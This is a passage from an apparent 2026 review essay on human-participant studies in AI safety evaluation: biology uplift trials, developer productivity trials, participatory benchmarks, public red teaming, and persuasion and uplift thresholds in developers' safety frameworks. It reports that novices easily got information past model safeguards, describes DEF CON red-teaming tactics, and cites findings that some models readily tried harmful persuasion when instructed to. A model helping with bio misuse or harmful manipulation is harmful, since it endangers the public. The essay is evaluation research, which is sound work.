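Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several frontier models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

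In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a laboratory. After four hours of training in using language models, 153 novices worked alone on practical tasks for eight weeks. Half had the internet and frontier models with safety classifiers switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

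| Study | Participants | Kind of task | Uplift ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written research | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer-based | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The two 2026 intervals don't quite overlap. They aren't directly comparable, since one ratio is for accuracy on problems and the other is for finishing a whole sequence of practical work. But anyone who had seen only the computer-based result would have expected models to help much more in the laboratory than they did. The experts and experienced forecasters whom Hong's team surveyed also expected much more, predicting that 27% of people with models would finish and 12% of those without.

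Benchmark scores can be poor proxies for misuse risk. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a benchmark score would have overstated how much the models helped novices, even on tasks done at a computer. Bean's medical trial found the same pattern. Laboratory work adds a further gap, because people may know what to do and still fail to do it. A high benchmark score is therefore a reason to run a study with people, but it doesn't prove what they could do. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't answer the questions probably won't be much help in the laboratory.

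The participants' clumsiness does not explain the whole laboratory result, though. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and that newer models also cope better with poor prompts. A trial with current models may therefore show some of the missing uplift.

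### A worked case: experienced software developers

Software studies are easier to discuss openly than biosecurity studies, where researchers have to withhold many details. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has run the best-known trial in software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects, each of which they had worked on for an average of five years.

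The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each, and usually recorded their screens. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Randomising jobs instead of people let the researchers compare each developer with themselves, which helps when there are only 16. Fixing the jobs before randomising them also avoided a problem with studies that count lines of code or completed changes, where a developer can look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

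The outcome was the percentage change in time:

Change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected AI to save time, and the developers still thought it had after they finished. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

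| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers' time forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made. They did each job only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the AI's work. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might have felt like working faster.

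Beliefs changed more in Hong's laboratory, perhaps because a failed experiment is harder to overlook than slow progress. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. A developer can't replace an uplift study by asking testers whether the model was useful.

The slowdown may not apply to other settings. The developers knew their code far better than most people know theirs, and that familiarity and the size of the projects probably left less for AI to add. A LessWrong reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeat trials might find if the effect varied as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The plausible range ran from jobs taking 55% less time to 193% more.

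### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). They consider both figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data.

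More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some jobs for the same reason. One held back jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. AI saves 20% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the other six jobs, the trial shows no saving.

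METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment worse. Some developers ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, so it was hard to measure how long a task had taken. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that their estimates are more likely too low than too high, though they don't claim to know by how much.

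Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on what people believe about AI's effect on their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a minor interactive dashboard. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

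In METR's newest design, all participants use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the jobs that suited AI best. However, like Reflection's trial, the pilot measures the difference between two models, so it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added over working without AI.

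Another option is for a company to let outsiders examine its internal evidence. METR did so for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning as they could with a published trial.

### A standard for harmful uplift

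Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure uplift on harmful tasks, or "harmful capability uplift", as standard practice. They propose using HCI methods, which researchers have applied almost entirely to benign tasks such as writing and medical decisions. Each study would have at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people add anything to the model's answers or just pass them on. It can also show, as in Zhang's study, that people are getting less from the model than it can produce alone.

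Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they would use harmless proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar two tasks are and testing whether results on one predict results on the other. Their example threshold for an acceptable proxy is that it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. A proxy could meet that threshold and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check whether results on the harmless tasks predict results on the dangerous one.

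They also argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so a study should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety (fivefold, in their example). To claim that a model is safe, a developer needs more than a non-significant difference. The developer should set a limit in advance and show that the plausible effects fall within it, using an equivalence test.

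*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* strikes a different balance, proposing a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false alarms, but with the same number of participants it would also miss more real effects. Vaccaro's priorities seem better for a test meant to catch catastrophic misuse.

Hong's trial shows why a null result needs this treatment. Its confidence interval excludes a fivefold increase in completing the core tasks but not a doubling. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an uplift of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Whether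 this is reassuring depends on whether a doubling would be acceptable, which is not a statistical question.

The participants may also have been less capable than the people developers worry about. Most were undergraduates, and they worked part-time for eight weeks, while a determined group could take a year and recruit someone with experience. More training might have helped, although participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. In other ways, the trial made success easier than it would be in reality, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and switched off the safety classifiers.

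The ratio can mislead when samples are small. Vaccaro and colleagues treat uplift as infinite if nobody succeeds without the model, and interpret this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But if 6.6% of people can succeed without a model, as in Hong's trial, a control group of 20 has about a one in four chance of containing no successes (0.934²⁰ ≈ 0.26). A single success in the group with the model would then trigger the most serious warning by chance. Hong's trial was the largest public one of its kind, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory trials with only 8 and 10 people.

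To avoid repeating a large study for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past studies to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and testing people again when the prediction crosses a threshold. This would need many studies with comparable tasks and participants. Their review found nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, several of which didn't report how many people took part.

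## What can affected people add to the choice of what is tested?

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what to count, such as missed diagnoses, changed opinions or finished laboratory tasks, before they recruited anyone. In participatory design, the people a system affects help make that decision by identifying which harms matter, who suffers them and what a good response would be. For example, an experiment could measure how often a chatbot gives blind people dangerous cooking advice, but only after someone has thought to look for it.

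### From Scandinavian workplaces to chatbots

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Large US companies adopted the method for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to improve quality and save time and money. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), this gave consumers better products but was very unlikely to give the participants any power.

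People now use "participation" for anything from a survey to a veto. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale with four modes of participation. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical hospital testing a chatbot for its patients.

| Mode | What participants do | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give their preferences | Patients rate replies that the hospital has picked |
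| Inclusion | Discuss particular design choices | Patients and staff debate how bluntly the chatbot should give bad news |
| Collaboration | Help create the options | Patients write the test questions and scoring guide with staff |
| Ownership | Shape the whole process | A patients' group decides what to test and can stop the launch |

### Harms that disabled people found

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a safety benchmark that Microsoft built with disabled people. More than 100 of them joined five one-hour online workshops, and they and Microsoft's red teamers looked for ways models failed disabled users. Red teamers and disabled contributors then spent five working sessions sorting the failures into twelve categories of harm. The team dropped any proposed harm that the disabled contributors didn't recognise as meaningful, even if it was easy to measure.

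In one example, a blind person asks how to cook an egg, and the model tells them to touch the hot pan to check whether it's done. In another, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside, and the model gives them a thorough one. Neither reply contains abusive or illegal content. The second is exactly what the user asked for, but a clinician or someone with agoraphobia would see that it reinforces the user's fear.

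The team put 175 prompts to three models from Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Four annotators with experience of disability judged the replies, with two assigned to each. About one in seven ordinary, well-meant requests got a harmful answer. OpenAI's automated moderation tool flagged only 1% of the replies that the annotators had labelled harmful, and an automated hate-speech detector flagged only 2%.

The classifiers in that comparison are a weak baseline because they weren't built to catch bad cooking advice. A current judge model with the twelve categories in its scoring guide might do much better, but the paper doesn't test one. Such a guide would still depend on someone first identifying the categories.

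The annotators also disagreed with each other on 143 of the 525 replies. On whether a reply was pitying, their agreement was barely better than chance. A fifth person, a red teamer without experience of disability, settled these disputes and labelled 57 of the disputed replies harmful, nearly half of the 124 harmful replies in the final count. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this person noticed fewer subtle harms than the annotators did. So disabled people could veto a category, but they did not have the final say on disputed replies. The team plans to add the prompts to an open-source red-teaming tool, and the paper reports no changes to the three models.

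### Asking people to write the rules

Two older projects asked people how a model should behave. This is relevant to testing because evaluators need some idea of what a good reply looks like before they can score one.

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google DeepMind project that held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants, all in the US, came from four groups that met separately: women, Latino people, African American people and Southeast Asian people. The researchers chose borderline sample conversations, which participants rated for appropriateness, discussed for 90 minutes and then rated again.

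In one sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks a chatbot about scholarships for a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, and it says they are probably eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it replies that they are no longer "considered underprivileged". One participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't tell and to send the user to someone who could. The participants worried that a confident guess could put someone off applying, which a test for toxic language would miss.

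The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with rules that developers had published for three chatbots, including Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind system. The table shows how many rules of each kind each set contains. Some rules count as more than one kind.

| Kind of rule | STELA (38 rules) | Claude (57) | Sparrow (23) | Llama 2 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 5 | 25 | 9 | 11 |
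| Be impartial | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Be helpful | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Be factual | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Respect human rights | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Participants added impartiality, a criterion almost absent from the developers' lists, but none of their rules was about human rights, and only Claude's set mentioned existential risk. They may have left these out because the samples were mostly about insults and stereotypes. People respond to what researchers show them, so a workshop is a poor way to find out which risks can be ignored. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves, although outside experts checked that the wording matched what participants had said.

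Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further in 2023 and trained a model on the public's rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 US adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own once they had cast enough votes. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement:

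Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The statements included in the model's "constitution", the written principles used in its training, scored at least about 0.723. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and narrowly miss being included. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group but only 60% of the smaller group would score 0.60, even though most people supported it.

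*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Unlike a simple majority vote, the formula lets a smaller group block a statement, but it protects only people whose votes differ enough to put them in a group of their own. With two groups, twenty deaf participants would hardly change either group's share.

The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic's own. It also included a rule that the model should prefer replies that are accessible and adaptable for disabled people, while Anthropic's had no specific focus on this. The focus groups had also asked for accessibility, so two very different methods revealed the same gap in Anthropic's published rules.

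The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased than the other in all nine categories, and the difference was relatively large for disability. The two models had similar maths and language scores. The public's input changed what the model learned but not what the researchers tested. They used only standard tests, none of which measured whether the replies were easier for disabled people to use.

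The researchers also made most of the decisions in between. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report it. That reason would be weaker for today's agents, some of which can send email. All the voters lived in the US, which matters if attitudes to AI vary between countries as much as the results of DeepMind's persuasion studies did.

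### OpenAI's survey and its clinicians

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

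The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which could partly explain why its rankings matched people's, regardless of the Model Spec's content.

Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't go back to participants to check whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

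OpenAI's work with clinicians had a more direct effect on testing. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI announced at the same time that its standard tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

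OpenAI picked these areas and the clinicians confirmed the choice, so the clinicians probably had more influence over what counts as a good reply than over which harms to test. They agreed with each other about replies only 71% to 77% of the time. The announcement doesn't mention a panel of people who had been through such a crisis themselves. Those people might care about different things, such as whether being given a helpline number feels like being turned away.

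Clinicians later helped with risks that build up over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how they advised on when ChatGPT should keep a short note of warning signs from an earlier conversation and how long it should consider that note. OpenAI now has tests that run across several conversations, which partly addresses the complaint that safety tests are static.

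### Public red teaming

Members of the public can also look for failures directly. In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, spent two and a half days trying to make eight language models fail. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that took part. The challenges covered 21 topics, from cybersecurity to human rights, so participants had more say over how to attack the models than over which failures to look for.

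According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the hackers' tricks resembled ordinary conversation. Someone who mentions their preferences or personal circumstances may unintentionally push a model to tell them what they want to hear.

Outsiders can't check whether a particular company fixed its failures, because the data don't identify which company's model wrote each reply. Suresh and colleagues point out that in red teaming generally, the development team decides what to do with the findings.

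Later events were more focused. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's DEF CON event as less flashy and closer to a realistic evaluation. In late 2024, Singapore's government had more than 350 people from nine countries test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages (Singapore AISI, *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). The Singapore exercise made better use of the public, since a tester in California would probably miss an insult that depends on local knowledge.

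### Legitimacy without power

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation gains legitimacy or free labour from people without giving them real influence. They note that required consultations in city planning can become performances in which experts ignore what residents say. They doubt that companies can do much better, because lasting partnerships with communities cost money and are hard to combine with a product that has to spread everywhere.

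In October 2025, OpenAI set up a council of outside experts on well-being, and said in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it would remain responsible for its own decisions. In January 2026, the council unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan for an erotic "adult mode", partly because users might become emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

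OpenAI shelved the plan in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) partly credits the advisers, while Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) mentions only investors and internal teams. The advisers may well have helped, but they had no power to stop the launch, and they were experts rather than the teenagers or lonely users they worried about.

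Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping the final say, because someone has to weigh the wider risks of a rule. OpenAI's survey participants ranked replies to individual prompts, without having to consider whether a permissive rule would expose children to erotica or make mass manipulation easier. Those risks sometimes justify overruling participants, but companies should still tell them what happened to their suggestions. OpenAI did so by publishing an account of the proposals it declined as well as those it adopted.

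Sloane and colleagues propose asking for consent, paying people for their work and designing each consultation for its setting. They also want longer partnerships and a public database of failed participation efforts. Some of these steps, such as payment, are easy. DeepMind paid its focus group members $150 each. Microsoft's veto suggests that a company can also hand over a specific decision without giving up control of the whole product.

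### Who is the community?

The Scandinavian workers knew which machines they would use. A general-purpose model has no defined group of users, and Suresh and colleagues argue that this puts a "participatory ceiling" on how much any community can shape it. Developers end up asking people abstract questions. A teacher may have much more to say about a tutoring chatbot in their own classroom than about whether a model should above all be respectful or clear.

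Their answer is to work in one domain at a time. They imagine patient groups pooling recordings of different accents and dialects to improve a tool that transcribes medical appointments. The groups would also choose which risks to audit, such as poor care for Black mothers. Each clinic could then build on that work and decide with its patients whether to use the tool.

Some researchers now involve affected people in building tests. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) presents Samiksha, a healthcare chatbot benchmark whose categories and judgments come jointly from community members and domain experts. *MonitrLLM* (2026) offers a browser extension and software that communities can host themselves, and they can adapt the reports to the problems they want to track.

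Working in one domain makes it much clearer whom to ask, but the developer of the underlying model can still ignore the answers. Some harms also span domains. The people who spotted the egg and agoraphobia problems were linked by disability rather than by industry. A biological attack could affect everyone, but very few people know which laboratory steps a test should cover.

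## Which developers use studies with people in their safety evaluations?

Researchers and affected people can show that a test is needed, but the developer decides whether to run it before a release. A developer may publish a study with people as research unconnected to a particular model launch. It may report the study in a system card, where readers can weigh it alongside other safety tests. Or it may tie the study to a threshold in its safety framework, so that a bad enough result would require safeguards or delay the release.

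A large study doesn't necessarily have much influence on a release. OpenAI published its four-week ChatGPT trial with MIT, which 981 people finished, as research. Google's test of whether Gemini 3 Pro had become dangerously manipulative was smaller, with 610 participants, but Google used the result in deciding whether to release the model.

### Six developers and five questions

The table shows, for each question, the most consequential use of studies with people that each developer appears to have published since 2024. "Threshold" means the study informed a decision under the developer's safety framework. "Not reported" means there seems to be no public report, though the developer may have run unpublished studies.

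| Developer | Reliance on wrong advice | Persuasion | Warnings | Long-term effects | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Not reported | With people (threshold) | Not reported | With people (research) | With people (threshold) |
| OpenAI | Not reported | With people (threshold) in 2024; no threshold since 2025 | With people (research) | With people (research); automated only in system cards | With people (research) |
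| Anthropic | Not reported | With people (research) in 2024; automated only in 2026 system card | With people (research) | Automated only (research) | With people (threshold) |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | With people (model report, 2024) |
| xAI | Not reported | Automated only | Not reported | Not reported | Automated only |
| DeepSeek | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

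Some of these entries fit their categories only loosely. Google DeepMind's long-term study lasted five days. OpenAI's entry for warnings is the Kenyan study of alerts to clinicians, and Anthropic's is its experiment on permission requests in Claude Code. Anthropic's entry for long-term effects is its automated search of Claude conversations, which couldn't follow users over time.

The empty column is the most surprising, because researchers have well-tested and fairly inexpensive experiments for measuring whether people follow wrong advice, yet none of the six developers appears to have reported one for a new model. Developers do report how often their models make things up, but those rates don't measure whether people rely on the false answers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what companies disclose, notes that OpenAI keeps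 a public web page of safety results that includes hallucinations.

One likely reason for the gap is that safety frameworks are written to prevent severe events, such as terrorist attacks. They are not designed for small harms to many people, such as ten thousand people each taking slightly bad advice about a rash, even if the total harm is large. Developers could still report a study of these smaller harms in a system card, which covers much more than the framework does.

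### Google's persuasion threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests for manipulation, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

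Google DeepMind first reported the results two months later in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The study resembled the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Of the 610 participants, all in the UK, 421 talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them and 189 read flashcards. An ethics committee run by Google DeepMind but chaired and staffed by outside academics approved the study.

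Google then compares the result with an "alert threshold", set below the critical level to give early warning. If a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. Google can release a model that reaches the critical level only after an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk, based on a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough). Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but it did not come near the alert threshold. Google judged the model acceptable to release after it stayed below the critical levels for every risk in the framework.

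This is the clearest current example of a release decision informed by a persuasion study with people. Outsiders will find it hard to evaluate, though, because the manipulation section of the report doesn't give a number for the alert threshold that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below.

Google also found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison could have missed a small one. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points for an outcome seen in half of people. As with uplift, small increases could add up over several models without showing up in any single comparison. Google also compares every model with the flashcards, which partly guards against this.

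The study was also much smaller than the nine studies Akbulut and colleagues published the following March. They found differences between countries, so a UK sample is a narrow basis for deciding to release a model worldwide.

Google hasn't committed to repeating the study for each model. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still calls the manipulation level exploratory. It allows alert thresholds to draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information", and its rules on testing don't specify a study with people. The framework is also less strict about this risk than about some others. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a manipulative model, on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

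Google still seems to take the subject seriously. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, according to its contents list, compared with about 12 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and 7 to cybersecurity. The list also has an entry for independent external testing in the manipulation section.

### A persuasion study doesn't make a model refuse

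Google also ran an automated test of how often its models use manipulative tactics, with another chatbot playing the user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help someone decide. Google saw no sign that this made the model more effective. It based its decision mainly on the study with people, because the critical level concerns what a malicious user could achieve with the model.

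An outside test suggests that this approach can miss models' willingness to argue for harmful positions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models tried to persuade users of plainly harmful positions when instructed to. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time.

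Google published the most thorough test of persuasion on people, yet its model most readily attempted harmful persuasion. These results are compatible because Google tested whether Gemini could change people's minds much more than existing materials could, and a model can readily argue for something terrible without being unusually good at it. Developers need to test both how persuasive a model is and whether it refuses, because a refusal protects people however persuasive the model is.

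Refusal rates also vary a lot by topic. Claude Opus 4.6 readily promoted conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments, although its predecessor had often refused requests on FAR.AI's harmful topics.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tied persuasion studies with people to a release threshold before Google did. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" on four risks, including persuasion, and could not release any model still rated above "medium" after safeguards. For the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, OpenAI surveyed people about political topics before and after they read or heard the model's arguments. In the voice study, which had more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o was less persuasive than humans. Its written arguments narrowly reached "medium", the highest rating GPT-4o received for any of the four risks.

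OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also has to be new, measurable, plausible, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

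The change is still in effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity, under xAI's own framework. For its Grok 4 card, xAI tested manipulation without human participants, using MakeMeSay, an automated game created by OpenAI in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word.

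There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. In Kalla's field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed people's views, and in Hackenburg's experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation faded within ten months. Persuasion of this kind is slow and often reversible, unlike an epidemic. But the replacements don't measure whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. A ban on political campaigning governs what customers may do, and investigators can act only on the operations they notice. OpenAI could have moved the study out of its framework and kept reporting it in system cards.

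### What Anthropic tests on people

Anthropic published its main persuasion experiment as research. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus and colleagues had 3,832 people rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. The claims were about issues on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as online content moderation. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, were about as persuasive as arguments written by people. Each generation of Claude was also more persuasive than the one before.

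The researchers also tried to replace the participants with a model. They asked Claude to rate the same arguments, but its ratings did not correlate well with the changes in people's opinions.

That finding raises a concern about Anthropic's current approach. Anthropic now has a threshold for harmful manipulation, as Google does, but the influence-campaign test in its September 2026 system card used simulated targets rather than people. The model had scored within the range associated with a threshold, which is when a study with people would be most useful.

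Anthropic has gone further than the other developers in evaluating biological weapons risks. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. The evidence included an uplift trial in which people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet. It was sensible to treat a small trial as a reason for caution once Anthropic could no longer show that the model was safe. Anthropic didn't claim that the trial proved the model dangerous.

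### Uplift trials at the other developers

Google also considered an uplift trial in its safety evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded it. It appears to be the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues later published. Participants had used several models, including the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only preliminary results were available. Google disclosed both limits and treated the trial as one signal among several. Its other evidence came from exam questions, expert red teaming and tests by outside specialists.

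Sharing a trial this way lets several companies use one expensive study without each recruiting its own novices. But the result applies to models that were already on sale, so each developer still has to judge how much its new model differs from them.

OpenAI's framework permits laboratory studies as "deep dives" that follow up on faster, routine tests, but doesn't require them for each model. The routine biology tests for GPT-6 Astra seem to have been mostly benchmarks. OpenAI scored refusals as correct answers so that declining to help wouldn't make the model look less capable. The score is therefore a cautious estimate of the model's knowledge, but it doesn't measure what a person could do with that knowledge.

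OpenAI also has less need for an uplift trial to choose its current safeguards. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" for biological and chemical risk and applies the matching safeguards without waiting for proof that the models help novices. A trial could show that these safeguards are stricter than necessary, or help decide whether a model has reached the next level, "Critical". But a company in a hurry to release a model has little reason to run a trial just to confirm its decision.

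Meta published two uplift studies in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on the model. In one, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking tasks with and without Llama 3. In the other, pairs of participants planned a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Neither study found significant uplift compared with using the internet alone. Meta had a particularly good reason to check before release, because it publishes the weights of its Llama models and can't withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

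Meta appears to have disclosed less about its next generation of models. The Future of Life Institute counted one page on the most severe risks in a 14.5-page model card, apparently the one for Llama 4, compared with 16 pages in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini. Page counts are a crude measure because they don't show whether the pages describe an excellent trial or only benchmarks.

DeepSeek published a safety assessment with its 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model. The assessment used benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and didn't use human participants to address any of the five questions in the table. Outside researchers have done more with human participants, as in the large Chinese trial of DeepSeek on medical questions. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, researchers can keep studying the same model indefinitely, which they often can't do with a model that only the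 developer hosts.

### Emotional reliance without users

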